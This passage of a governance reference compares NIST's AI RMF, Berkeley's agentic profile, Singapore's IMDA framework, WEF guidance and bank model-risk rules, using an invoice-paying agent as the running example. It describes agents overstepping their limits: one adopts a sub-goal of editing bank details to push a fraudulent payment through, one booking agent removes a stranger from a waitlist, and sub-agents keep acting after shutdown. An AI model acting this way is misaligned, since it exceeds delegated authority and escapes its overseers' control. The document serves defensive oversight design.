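Manage 2.4 gives less protection when the agent's intended use is described broadly. Under version 1, any attempt by the agent to edit a bank account is plainly inconsistent with its intended use and a good reason to stop it. Version 2 makes editing accounts part of the intended use, so a fraudulent change looks normal until the real supplier complains. The company can fix this by describing the intended use more precisely, for instance by allowing a change only after a clerk has phoned the supplier on a number already on file.

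The head of finance also needs a way to disable part of the system without shutting all of it down. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, reproduces a Playbook suggestion for Manage 2.4 that covers deactivating "AI system components" as well as whole systems. Disabling the editing tool while payments continue would be a sensible first response to a suspicious change of account.

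Disconnecting the agent becomes harder as its authority grows. People approve about 1,000 invoices a month (50 each working day) under version 1, but only about 300 (15 a day) under version 2. If the head of finance disconnects the agent, staff have to process all 200 invoices that arrive each day, and a department that has shrunk to suit version 2 will struggle. Under Manage 2.1, organisations should consider viable alternatives that don't use AI. Here, that means keeping enough trained clerks, or an arrangement to borrow some, for as long as the agent has the wider authority.

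### What the company has to invent

NIST's outcomes apply to AI systems, so a company has to break each system down into decision rights itself. For example, NIST suggests that an AI system inventory hold documentation, links to source code, incident response plans, data dictionaries and contact details. A company could use such an inventory to find out when a model was last refreshed, which is one of NIST's own examples, but not which of its agents can change a supplier's bank account, unless it had added a field for that. The inventory template in COSO's guidance on generative AI also lacks such a field.

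The Playbook uses the phrase "delegation of authorities" several times, in reference to the personnel who design, deploy and monitor an AI system. A company could fully document their authority, including that the head of operations may approve changes to the agent, and still have no record of what the agent may approve. The simplest remedy is to also ask what authority the agent has been given.

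The Playbook is more useful on ownership. It suggests that organisations document who is ultimately responsible for the AI's decisions and whether that person knows its intended uses and limitations. Govern 1.7, which covers retiring systems, includes a question about whether the person who receives concerns about an AI system has the authority to "modify, limit, or stop" it. This is close to ISO's definition of a risk owner. But the organisation may skip the question, and a finance department might never come across it because it concerns complaints that the AI no longer meets an ethical framework.

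Several of NIST's provisions could trigger a review when the agent's authority changes. Organisations should keep applying the Map function as context, capabilities, risks and impacts evolve. The Playbook also advises them to outline change management requirements and to have staff acknowledge "substantial AI system changes". An editing tool is a new capability, so the company should apply Map again when it adds one. The higher payment limit is a less obvious case, because the agent was always able to pay €5,000 but the company had forbidden it. NIST doesn't define "substantial", so the company needs its own rule that covers both changes.

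NIST's framework also has no method for enforcing an agent's authority while it is working. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) makes this criticism of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act, and proposes adding a layer of executable policies, escalation to people and gradual delegation. The criticism is accurate but slightly unfair to NIST's framework, which was meant to apply to any AI system. The *Manage* part of NIST's Playbook does recommend "business rules" that restrict a system's outputs in certain contexts, and the €1,000 limit is such a rule. The company still has to decide on the amount and build the block. NIST deals with agents' identities and permissions in separate work.

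### Berkeley's profile for agents

A profile adapts NIST's framework to a particular technology or sector. NIST published one for generative AI in July 2024 and released a concept note for another on critical infrastructure in April 2026, according to the project's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. Other organisations have written profiles for agents. Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February 2026, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a draft profile. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) calls Berkeley's profile the most comprehensive framework for agent risk publicly available in March 2026, but otherwise criticises it severely.

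The profile by Madkour and colleagues directly addresses the authority that NIST leaves implicit. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising, the profile recommends that organisations have agent-specific policies covering agents' delegated decision-making authority, access to tools and ability to generate sub-goals. PPC Land uses the word "mandates", but the profile comes from a university centre, which cannot oblige anyone to follow it.

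Sub-goals, the least familiar of these, are intermediate aims that an agent sets for itself on the way to the aim it was given. Suppose version 2 of the invoice agent has to pay an invoice for €4,800, and the bank account on the invoice differs from the one on file. To get the invoice paid, the agent may adopt the sub-goal of making the two accounts match, and it has a tool to do so, although nobody instructed it to redirect money to a new account. A policy on sub-goals could require the agent to escalate whenever it would have to change a record to complete a payment.

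The profile also deals well with the case where a reviewer approves the higher limit one day and the editing tool another. Madkour and colleagues consider an agent's risk to be more than the sum of its functions' risks, because new and more severe threats can emerge when capabilities combine. Organisations should therefore test capabilities in combination. For the invoice agent, that means switching on both of version 2's powers and sending a forged change of bank details followed by an invoice.

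Berkeley's scale of autonomy has six levels. At L0 the agent has no autonomy and a person controls it directly. At L5 it has full autonomy and its users only observe. The levels in between represent increasing independence. Madkour and colleagues want governance to scale with the degree of agency, where a simpler policy would divide systems into autonomous ones and the rest. At L4 and L5 they call for enhanced oversight, including:

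- emergency shutdown
- comprehensive logs of the agent's activity
- permissions managed by role

Oversight is also tiered. Automated monitoring handles routine actions, people review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee takes the most critical issues. For example, the company could have software monitor ordinary payments, a clerk review every change of bank details, and a committee decide whether the agent should have the editing tool at all. Automatic alerts should go out when the agent gains access or makes a decision without authorisation. To configure these alerts, the company first has to record which decisions are authorised.

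Shutdown can be partial or complete. In response to a trigger, the organisation may restrict particular capabilities, authorisations or resources, with manual shutdown as a last resort. The organisation should investigate the cause and decide what needs fixing before it reactivates the agent. This process resembles re-authorisation, but it follows a failure, whereas version 2 is a planned expansion of an agent that has not failed.

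Responsibilities extend beyond the organisation that runs the agent. Developers should build defences suited to the agent's autonomy, and vendors should be open about risks in the workflow. Corporate buyers should put safeguards for agents into their contracts and require suppliers to disclose autonomy levels, while end users should give clear objectives and read approval prompts before accepting them. This division of work is sensible, but it leaves the risk owner inside the buyer's company unidentified. Madkour and colleagues acknowledge that greater autonomy makes it harder to attribute actions and liability.

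### Do the checks come too late?

Stanford Law School mainly objects that the profile's controls suit agents that work in separate, reviewable steps. Under Map 3.5, Berkeley's version of NIST's outcome on human oversight, a checkpoint can follow a set period without supervision, a set number of calls to other software, or a request outside the agent's scope. But an agent drafting a report may search, retrieve data, pass work to another agent and revise the result in one continuous run. It may have made the important decisions before it reaches the set number of calls. Stanford's article instead recommends approval before sensitive actions.

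The invoice agent illustrates the objection. Under version 2, its unapproved payments average about €716, so the agent would pay out roughly €36,000 before a checkpoint set at every 50 payments. The bank-details fraud takes only two actions, an edit and a payment, and would probably finish long before the checkpoint. Both actions are within version 2's scope, so the trigger for requests outside scope would not fire either. Requiring a clerk's approval before any change of bank details would stop the fraud if the clerk phoned the real supplier.

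But the profile has more advance controls than the article implies. According to PPC Land, high-risk actions trigger mandatory human review, and organisations validate an agent's plans before it carries them out. Payments are also easier to control than reports, because each one passes through the payment system as a separate instruction, where the company can block it. Stressing the gaps helps the article promote its own catalogue of 48 controls.

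Its point about sub-delegation is harder to answer. An agent may pass part of its task to other agents, share login credentials with them and start several processes at once. Stopping the first agent doesn't stop the others. If the invoice agent used a second agent to update supplier records, the second agent could keep changing accounts after the head of finance halted all payments, and those changes could affect payments once they resumed. The Berkeley profile recommends securing the mechanisms of delegation, but the company would need a list of every agent acting under the first one's authority before it could stop them all.

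Stanford's article also raises doubts about whether an organisation can fix an agent's scope in advance when agents choose tools and request permissions as they work. An organisation can do this for the invoice agent, as long as the agent cannot grant itself a tool. A more general assistant, with access to email, files and a web browser, would be much harder to confine by listing what it may do.

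### One level for many decision rights

A single autonomy level is easy for a board to understand and for a buyer to request from a vendor, and it provides a quick way to decide which agents need a shutdown mechanism. To test whether it can also record the agent's authority, the next table breaks version 2 down into separate rights and lists the consequences of a serious error in each.

| What the agent does under version 2 | Part played by people | Result of a serious error |
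|---|---|---|
| Chases missing delivery notes | None | An annoyed supplier |
| Pays invoices up to €5,000 | None before payment | Up to €5,000, repeated across a day's invoices |
| Edits suppliers' addresses | None | Letters go to the wrong place |
| Edits suppliers' bank details | None | All later payments to a supplier go to a fraudster |
| Prepares invoices above €5,000 | A clerk approves each one | A badly prepared form, which the clerk may catch |

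The agent performs the first four tasks alone, so they all belong near L5 on a scale of human involvement, even though they range from harmless to very dangerous. The invoices above €5,000 involve the largest sums but belong lower on the scale because a person makes the decision.

The company could rate the whole agent by its most autonomous task. This would prudently place version 2 near L5 and bring in the stricter controls. But version 1 also pays invoices and chases delivery notes without help, so it would get the same level. The company could therefore raise the limit from €1,000 to €5,000, add the editing tool and truthfully tell its board that the agent's autonomy level had not changed.

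An average would be worse because every harmless task the agent performed under close supervision would lower the figure. Someone could bring an agent below L4, and so avoid the stricter controls, by giving it more trivial work.

It makes more sense to assign a level to each decision right and record the limit beside it. The entry for payments would be "acts alone, up to €5,000", and a change to either the level or the limit would be visible. A reviewer would still have to consider the entries together, as Madkour and colleagues recommend for capabilities.

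Levels can also go out of date. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists four changes that shift an agent's risk profile: an update to the underlying model, a larger set of tools, changed credentials and a changed environment. Version 2's editing tool adds to the agent's tools, and an engineer might change its credentials by copying the senior clerk's login for it. A level set at launch and never revisited would reflect neither change. The level is still useful for quickly choosing a minimum set of controls, but it cannot replace the table of rights and limits.

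### Who has the final say, the provider or the deployer?

A company doesn't control everything its agent can do if another firm trained the model. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) contrasts two views of who should have final authority over an AI system's actions.

The first view favours the provider because it knows the model's capabilities and weaknesses best and sees dangers first. Wang attributes this view to Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who argued in June 2026 for testing and auditing the most advanced models and blocking the release of any that fall short of safety standards. Anthropic's safety policy likewise relies on the company's own capability thresholds, risk reports and executive approvals.

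The second view favours the deployer, the organisation that authorises a particular action and bears the consequences. A provider cannot easily tell whether a supplier has really changed banks, whether a contract allows early payment, or who in the company has to sign. If the provider had the final say over such actions, it would have what Wang calls "authority without consequence".

Wang proposes that providers should constrain what models can do, and deployers should decide whether a given action goes ahead. To support this, he favours a scheme from earlier work, Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, in which each significant action has a certificate covering five stages: admissibility, opening, assumptions, approval and outcome. For a €4,800 payment to a supplier, the assumptions would include that the account on file belongs to that supplier. A clerk who could see that the agent had changed the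 account the day before would know to check that assumption.

NIST's framework addresses both developers and deployers. Under Govern 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about risks in both development and deployment. Each organisation therefore answers for its own decisions, and none of the framework's outcomes provides a way to settle conflicts between them. Wang goes a little too far in reading the framework as strongly on the deployer's side, on the grounds that organisations apply it according to their own requirements, risk tolerance and resources. Wang works for the company Ond Holdings and is arguing for a scheme that would place the controls with the deployer.

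His division is still sensible, and Amodei's argument is compatible with it because the two sides are mostly discussing different decisions. Amodei's argument is about releasing advanced models, not about who should approve an invoice.

When the provider updates the model, the agent's effective authority can widen without any decision by the company. If the company has already told the agent to pay every invoice that matches, and the new model counts invoices as matching more loosely, having the final say over each payment is of little use to the company. Under Manage 3.2, organisations should monitor the pre-trained models they build on. The company could also negotiate a contract that requires the provider to give notice of updates and keep the old version available while the company tests the new one on past invoices. Smaller customers may lack the bargaining power to get these terms,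 but they can still test the agent after an update and lower its limit until they have seen the results.

### Authority that changes with conditions

The frameworks described so far mostly have an organisation set an agent's authority and then review it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for a risk management framework for agents that combines governance over the whole lifecycle with continuous monitoring. An organisation that monitors an agent continuously could also expand or reduce the agent's authority as conditions change.

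Under the amended register entry, the invoice agent's limit already returns to €1,000 if the clerk's morning check fails its monthly test. A more dynamic version might lower the limit automatically on a day with an unusual number of new suppliers. Automatic reductions are fairly safe, since the worst result is usually extra work for the clerks and some late payments. Automatic increases are riskier. If software raised the limit after a month without errors, a fraudster could submit honest invoices for a month first, and no authorising manager would have made the decision. A company could reasonably automate reductions and require a signature for every increase.

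Gekker and colleagues based their priorities on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations. A risk management framework for agents ranked fourth for cost-effectiveness and tenth for importance, while permission frameworks for agents' interactions with other systems ranked third for importance. With so few participants, the exact rankings mean little, but the experts evidently thought existing frameworks were not enough. One of the authors co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, and the authors disclose that their recommendations could expand its market. For this reason, RAND, the research institute where several of them work, had the paper independently reviewed.

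### Where NIST's revision stands

NIST is revising the framework but had not published a new version by the end of August 2026. In a presentation dated 27 March, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among its future work. In June, NIST stated on the framework's main page that version 1.0 "is being revised". On 31 August, the Playbook's page still carried a notice that NIST was updating the framework and would then update the Playbook.

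NIST has released no document called "AI RMF 2.0", according to the compliance firm I.S. Partners, although the firm considers the newer profiles and technical publications a significant development of the framework. References to a version 2.0 need checking against NIST's site. A company that refers to the framework in a policy or contract should cite version 1.0 and the date.

The revision shows little sign of dealing with agents' authority. The only changes NIST specifies come from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST is working on agents separately. The March presentation promised guidelines on agent security and reported about 400 responses to a request for information, which asked, among other things, how to constrain and monitor an agent's access.

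The instruction on diversity could still unintentionally affect how organisations record authority. Govern 3.2, the outcome on human-AI configurations and oversight, belongs to a category whose title begins "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". If NIST deletes or rewrites that category, the outcome's number may change even if its text survives. A company that cites Govern 3.2 in its policies should therefore quote the wording as well as the number.

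## Singapore's governance framework for AI agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a governance framework for AI agents. IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it again on 5 June. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

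### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes what an agent can do under two headings. The first is action-space, the range of actions open to the agent, including the transactions it can execute. This depends on the agent's tools and the permissions attached to them. An agent that can only run code in a sealed-off test environment has a small action-space. Access to company databases or outside services enlarges it, especially if the agent can change records as well as read them. An agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing has a very large action-space, because it can do almost anything a person could do at the same screen.

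The other heading is autonomy. An agent that follows a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one that uses its own judgement. Autonomy also depends on human involvement, and IMDA describes four arrangements, from a person approving every action to a person only observing. Unlike Berkeley's single scale from L0 to L5, IMDA's framework puts what the agent can access or act on under a separate heading. IMDA cites the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) for this distinction.

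IMDA gives "authority" and "capabilities" as other names for action-space, which is unfortunate because an agent's action-space can differ from its delegated authority. If the finance director withdraws the invoice agent's right to pay but nobody changes the configuration, the agent's action-space still includes payments it no longer has the authority to make. Action-space is closest to what this reference calls permissions. The term is still useful because the company can compare the action-space with the delegated authority line by line and investigate any difference.

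A list of tools can also understate what an agent can do. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* describes an agent in Australia that was supposed to book a gym class, but found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. The invoice agent might find a similar weakness if the payment form accepted a bank account typed by hand, even though the agent could not edit the supplier's record. The company would have to test for that, since a list of tools would not reveal it.

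### Limits set before deployment

IMDA wants organisations to assess an agent's risks before they build or deploy it, and divides the risk factors into those that affect impact and those that affect likelihood. Most of the impact factors concern the agent's action-space, or what it is able to do, including whether it can access sensitive data or change records, and whether anyone can reverse those changes. The agent's autonomy and the task's complexity affect likelihood. Access to external systems appears under both, because an agent can damage those systems and can receive malicious instructions through them, for example in an emailed invoice.

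The organisation then limits the agent by giving it only the tools and data it needs, making it follow a set procedure where one exists, and preparing a way to take it offline. IMDA prefers limits that software enforces to limits written into the agent's instructions. For example, setting a supplier database to reject the agent's edits is safer than instructing the agent not to make them.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can turn this assessment into rules. Dayos, which sells business automation software, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample. It diagnoses another 30 per cent but needs an engineer's approval to act. It doesn't handle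 the last 10 per cent, which include changes to permissions. Dayos has in effect given each type of decision its own level of autonomy, which avoids the problem of rating a whole agent at once.

The payroll agent of Terminal 3, a data privacy company, is a closer match to the invoice agent. It can act only after the human resources director has issued a digital credential for that month's run. The credential specifies which employee records the agent may use, sets limits on expense claims and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it.

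The invoice agent has a limit per invoice but no ceiling on the total. A ceiling would work less well for invoices than for salaries, which a company knows in advance. Under version 2 the agent pays an average of €2,650,000 a month, so a margin of just 5 per cent would be €132,500, enough to let through a full day of duplicate payments. The ceiling would also miss misdirected payments, because they leave the total unchanged. The monthly expiry is probably the more useful feature to copy, because authority that nobody renews would lapse.

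IMDA also suggests that people should not be able to give an agent permissions greater than their own, and that organisations should clearly record such delegations. In a company that segregates duties, no single employee can both edit bank details and release payments, so no single employee could give an agent both rights. However, two managers could each grant one of them, so organisations also need to check the agent's combined permissions.

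### Approval points for the invoice agent

The table lists the action-space of each version and marks where a person has to approve. Version 2 again includes access to bank details.

| Action | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, orders and supplier records | Acts alone | Acts alone |
| Email suppliers about missing delivery notes | Acts alone | Acts alone |
| Pay invoices up to €1,000 | Acts alone | Acts alone |
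| Pay invoices above €1,000 and up to €5,000 | Approval point: clerk | Acts alone |
| Pay invoices above €5,000 | Approval point: clerk | Approval point: clerk |
| Edit suppliers' addresses and contacts | Outside action-space | Acts alone |
| Edit suppliers' bank details | Outside action-space | Acts alone |

Version 2 removes one approval point and adds two actions that have none. IMDA recommends requiring approval before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, before irreversible actions, and when an agent behaves unusually. It also suggests letting users set their own thresholds for approval. Under these recommendations, a change to a supplier's bank details would need approval. Suppliers rarely change banks, so a clerk could phone to confirm each change without much extra work.

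Payments are harder, because IMDA lists them among its examples of irreversible actions. Read literally, this would send all 4,000 invoices a month to a clerk and leave little reason to have the agent. IMDA's example elsewhere of a payment "above a predefined amount" is more practical, but IMDA gives no method for choosing the amount, so the company would need a loss calculation like the one in its ISO 31000 analysis. IMDA also lists sending an email as irreversible, although a needless reminder about a delivery note does hardly any harm, so Dayos was right to score severity and reversibility together.

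The criterion for unusual behaviour could provide a second defence against the bank-details fraud. The payment system could hold any payment to an account that has changed in the past 30 days, whatever the amount, until a clerk checks it.

### When approval becomes routine

An approval point only helps if the person approving pays attention. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has worked well in the past. It recommends short requests that make the risk clear. For example, a clerk is more likely to notice the risk in "Pay €4,800 to this supplier, whose bank account changed yesterday" than in three pages of logs. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written reason for approving or refusing.

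IMDA also recommends regular audits of the people who approve agents' proposals. A low override rate, meaning that they rarely reject or modify proposals, may indicate rubber-stamping, and very short response times may indicate fatigue.

Both measures are ambiguous, since a clerk may approve everything because everything is correct. Under version 2, people approve about 300 invoices a month. If 1 per cent of these contain an error, a careful clerk has only about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of a month with nothing to correct, so a month without overrides suggests that the clerk may not be checking carefully. If the agent improves and only 0.2 per cent contain an error, that chance rises to about 55 per cent. The override rate therefore becomes less informative as the agent becomes more reliable, which is also when clerks are most likely to stop reading.

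Cases with known answers are a better test. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook that follows the 2025 paper, recommends using them and rotating the people who approve. The invoice company already plants false duplicates to test its clerk's morning check, but a few a month would not be enough to judge the clerk. Suppose it plants 20 a month and sets the pass mark at 18. A clerk who catches 80 per cent of errors on average would still pass about one month in five, while a clerk who catches 90 per cent would fail about one month in three. The company should pool several months of results before drawing firm conclusions about either clerk.

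Another remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, can read files freely and needs approval to edit them, but each approval lasts for the whole session. If a later command looks suspicious, the agent has to ask again, even if the user has approved similar commands before. An accounts department could approve a landlord's first monthly invoice and review later ones only if the amount or bank account changed. The €5,000 limit has the same advantage, because it cuts the clerks' approvals from about 50 a day to 15 and gives them more time for each.

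### Who is responsible

IMDA divides responsibility inside the organisation among four groups:

- Senior decision makers, who include department heads, define the permitted uses of agents, the limits on their data access and the process for escalation.
- Product teams design, test and monitor the agents.
- Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and test for weaknesses.
- Users follow the usage policies and report problems.

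The invoice company's head of operations and head of finance both belong to the first group. IMDA doesn't separate the authorising manager from the risk owner, so a company could follow IMDA's division and still let operations raise the limit without telling finance. IMDA's case study of PwC Singapore is more precise about roles. A "use case owner" remains accountable for the agent system, the technology risk team advises on controls, and the developers put model changes through a standard process. But the system only drafts reports for people to check.

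IMDA recommends that contracts with outside suppliers clearly state each party's obligations, including those for security and data protection. The buyer should also ask what the agent can do and whether it logs its use of tools. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the buyer can narrow the agent's task or build its own controls. The drug company MSD confines agents built into its suppliers' software to that software by default. A similar rule would prevent an agent in the invoice company's email program from reaching the payment system.

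The framework does not settle who pays when an agent causes a loss. According to Mondaq's *Singapore Slings Agentic AI With A Model Governance Framework*, IMDA has published a separate discussion paper on legal responsibility that treats liability as unsettled.

### Seven dimensions from the World Economic Forum

The World Economic Forum's 2025 paper, written with the consultancy Capgemini, classifies agents by function, role (specialist or generalist), predictability, autonomy, authority, use case and environment. Autonomy and authority are separate design choices, which an organisation can set during assessment or adjust while the agent is running. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner has medium autonomy because it finds its own way around a home, but low authority because it can only move, sense and clean.

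Most of this classification is the same for both versions of the invoice agent. Both are specialists that plan their work in the same way, and both work in a moderately complex environment where some invoice senders are dishonest. A reviewer comparing the two profiles would see that the agent's authority rises, which an autonomy level alone might not show.

However, the paper places authority on a single scale from read-only access to full administrative control. A head of finance can't tell from a rating of "medium" whether the agent may pay €1,000 or €5,000, or whether it may redirect a supplier's money. IMDA's list of actions is a better basis for recording an agent's authority.

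The two documents also classify a higher payment limit differently. In the Forum's terms, it gives the agent more authority. In IMDA's terms, it changes the agent's action-space, because it changes the permissions on a tool, and increases the agent's autonomy, because it removes a human approval. The difference matters mainly because IMDA's rules for reviewing a change depend on its category.

IMDA and the Forum list the features that make an agent dangerous, whereas ISO 31000 and NIST's framework leave each company to identify them. IMDA also provides criteria for approval and ways to check that approvals still work. The Forum's paper links its classification to a risk register, a control plan with clear owners and a set of operating limits.

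### Changes after approval

IMDA recommends that organisations define what triggers a change review, such as model updates, modified tools, a new business context, unusual behaviour or new regulations. The depth of the review depends on the risk. Refining a prompt may need only a light review, while a model update or "autonomy adjustments" may need a full governance review. Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment.

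The editing tool in version 2 would trigger a review, but IMDA doesn't specify how thorough the review should be. The higher limit would get a full review if the company called it an adjustment to autonomy, and perhaps a lighter one if the company called it a new setting on the payment tool. The example of prompts is riskier still. Changing the agent's instructions from "pay if the invoice matches the order" to "pay unless the difference looks significant" is a prompt refinement, yet it lets the agent decide which differences matter. IMDA counts instructions among the factors that determine autonomy.

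IMDA also does not specify who approves a change, whether approval has to come before the change takes effect, or how to add up several small changes. The Forum's 2025 paper calls for continuous reassessment but does not specify these points either.

The World Economic Forum's 2026 playbook fills most of these gaps. It introduces the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a written record of what one agent may do in one workflow. The ACAP lists permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, the controls that enforce them, and the evidence the agent needs before it can receive more authority. A deployment owner and an accountable risk owner both sign it. The agent needs re-authorisation when its scope, tools, context or authority changes, and a log keeps each version. Under these rules, both parts of version 2 would need the risk owner's signature.

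When a company replaces the underlying model, it has to judge whether the change affects the agent's "practical mandate" and so requires re-authorisation. The playbook also leaves each organisation to decide what happens if the person running the agent and the risk owner disagree. The invoice company, for example, would need to settle in advance whether the head of finance can overrule the head of operations.

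### Evidence of use

IMDA's case studies show that companies already use tiered autonomy, restricted tools and approval points, but they are weaker evidence that the framework works. In one case, GovTech, the government's technology agency, began introducing coding agents in phases in October 2025, before the first version of the framework came out. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but none of the case studies reports how often people overrode an agent or how much its mistakes cost. Only Terminal 3's case involves an agent that makes payments.

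The Forum provides less evidence of practical use. Its 2025 paper relies on illustrations such as the vacuum cleaner, and its playbook describes the ACAP as an early contribution but gives no example of a company using one.

Testing may provide better evidence. On 14 October 2026 IMDA launched a starter kit for testing agents. The kit was developed in consultation with more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, according to The Straits Times. Testers check, among other things, whether an agent stayed within its permissions and whether its safeguards worked. IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms the same day, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). A test could show that the invoice agent never pays more than €5,000 without approval, but the company would still have to decide whether €5,000 was the right limit.

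## Bank rules on model risk and named responsibility

Banks have tested the software they use to make decisions for much longer than other companies have tested agents. They use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, how much capital to hold and which payments look fraudulent. If a model underestimates defaults, a bank can approve thousands of bad loans before the losses appear. Bank supervisors call this danger model risk, and the term also covers using a sound model for the wrong purpose.

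Banks manage model risk with an inventory of their models, an owner for each one, independent validation and monitoring. The owner usually works in the business unit that uses the model and is responsible for how the unit uses it. Validators, who had no part in building the model, check its design, data and results before the bank relies on it. The bank then monitors the model by comparing its predictions with what happened. Suppose a bank fitted a credit model on data from years of low unemployment. A validator might restrict it to small loans, and the owner would have to follow that restriction until the bank had seen how accurate the model was in a downturn.

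### SR 11-7, the guidance of 2011

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out these practices in joint guidance usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces it to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks had been relying on models that underestimated how much losses would coincide in a crash.

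Under SR 11-7, an inventory listed each model's purpose, its actual or expected use, any restrictions on that use, and the people responsible for developing and validating it. A restriction on use is the closest equivalent in model risk management to a limit on authority. For example, a bank could record that staff must not use a model approved for car loans to price mortgages. The guidance also called for banks to review each model at least once a year.

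The old guidance had no size threshold, according to Management Solutions' (2026) comparison of the old and new texts. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks invested heavily in validation cycles and documentation, and the guidance was applied more prescriptively than the agencies had intended, especially at community banks. In 2025 the OCC had to tell community banks that they did not need to validate their models every year.

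GARP (2026), an association of risk professionals, argues that AI agents strain a model risk framework built around periodic review, stable models and clearly bounded uses. If a vendor updated the invoice agent's model every month, a bank that reviewed it annually would run a dozen versions between reviews.

### SR 26-2, its replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, SR 26-2. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced it, also withdrew the OCC's handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too.

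The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". Simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules fall outside the definition. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out.

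The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They can still act if poor model risk management leads to a breach of the law or unsafe or unsound practices, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 26-2 keeps most of the old practices but gives banks more freedom in applying them. Validation generally comes before a model's first use. A bank that needs a model urgently can use it before validation, as long as it tells the people affected about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricted use. The agencies still want "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to force a change. They describe a model inventory as common industry practice and let each bank choose its fields. They also advise banks to identify the individuals responsible for development,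 validation and monitoring, but do not mention a model "owner".

Suppose a bank uses the invoice agent to pay its own suppliers. SR 26-2 does not cover the agent or a fixed rule that blocks payments above €5,000, but it probably covers a conventional statistical model that scores each invoice for fraud. The bank would therefore validate the fraud model under the guidance, but not the agent that decides what to do with the score.

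The bank could still use the guidance's ideas. Under SR 26-2, banks judge how material a model is by its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much depends on its output. The agent's unapproved payments nearly triple under version 2, which increases its exposure. The agencies also advise extra analysis and a review of existing controls when a bank extends a model beyond its original application. Editing bank details would be such an extension for an agent that started out matching invoices to orders.

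### What validation can and cannot settle

Validating the agent's model is different from approving what the agent may decide. Suppose the validators test the model on 3,000 past invoices of up to €1,000, and it matches all but six to the right order, an accuracy of 99.8 per cent. The test didn't involve the payment limit or the editing tool, so the result would be the same whether the bank then gave the agent version 1's authority or version 2's.

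| Question | Who answers it | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How accurately does the model match small invoices? | Validator | 99.8 per cent | 99.8 per cent |
| Did the test cover every size of invoice the agent may pay? | Validator | Yes | No, nothing above €1,000 |
| How much may the agent pay without approval? | Authorising manager, with the risk owner's agreement | €1,000 an invoice | €5,000 an invoice |
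| May it change a supplier's bank account? | Authorising manager, with the risk owner's agreement | No | Yes |

The validators can fix the gap in the second row by testing larger invoices, but one month's worth is too few. Version 2 brings in about 700 larger invoices a month. If the validators tested 700 and found a single error, the error rate would be 0.14 per cent, which would look even better than the result for small invoices. But a model with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent on larger invoices would have about a 14 per cent chance of making one error or none in a sample that size. With 3,000 larger invoices, the same model would have less than a 1 per cent chance of making six errors or fewer, so a result as good as the one for small invoices would be fairly convincing.

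More testing of this kind would not settle whether the agent should edit bank details. In the bank-details fraud, the model may read the forged email correctly, find the right supplier and update the record without a mistake. A validator testing how well it reads emails would count this as a success. The fault is that the bank gave the agent authority to redirect a supplier's money on the basis of an email alone. Similarly, under SR 26-2, a sound and accurate model can still carry high risk if a bank misuses it.

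A validator's report is therefore useful evidence for the person who sets the limit, but it can't replace that person's decision. A bank that files "validated" as its only approval has no record that anyone agreed to the €5,000 limit.

### The promised request for information

In April the agencies said they would soon issue a joint request for information on model risk, covering banks' use of AI, particularly generative and agentic AI. The request would collect comments and impose no rules. It was still only planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and there has been no clear sign of it since, so its questions are unknown.

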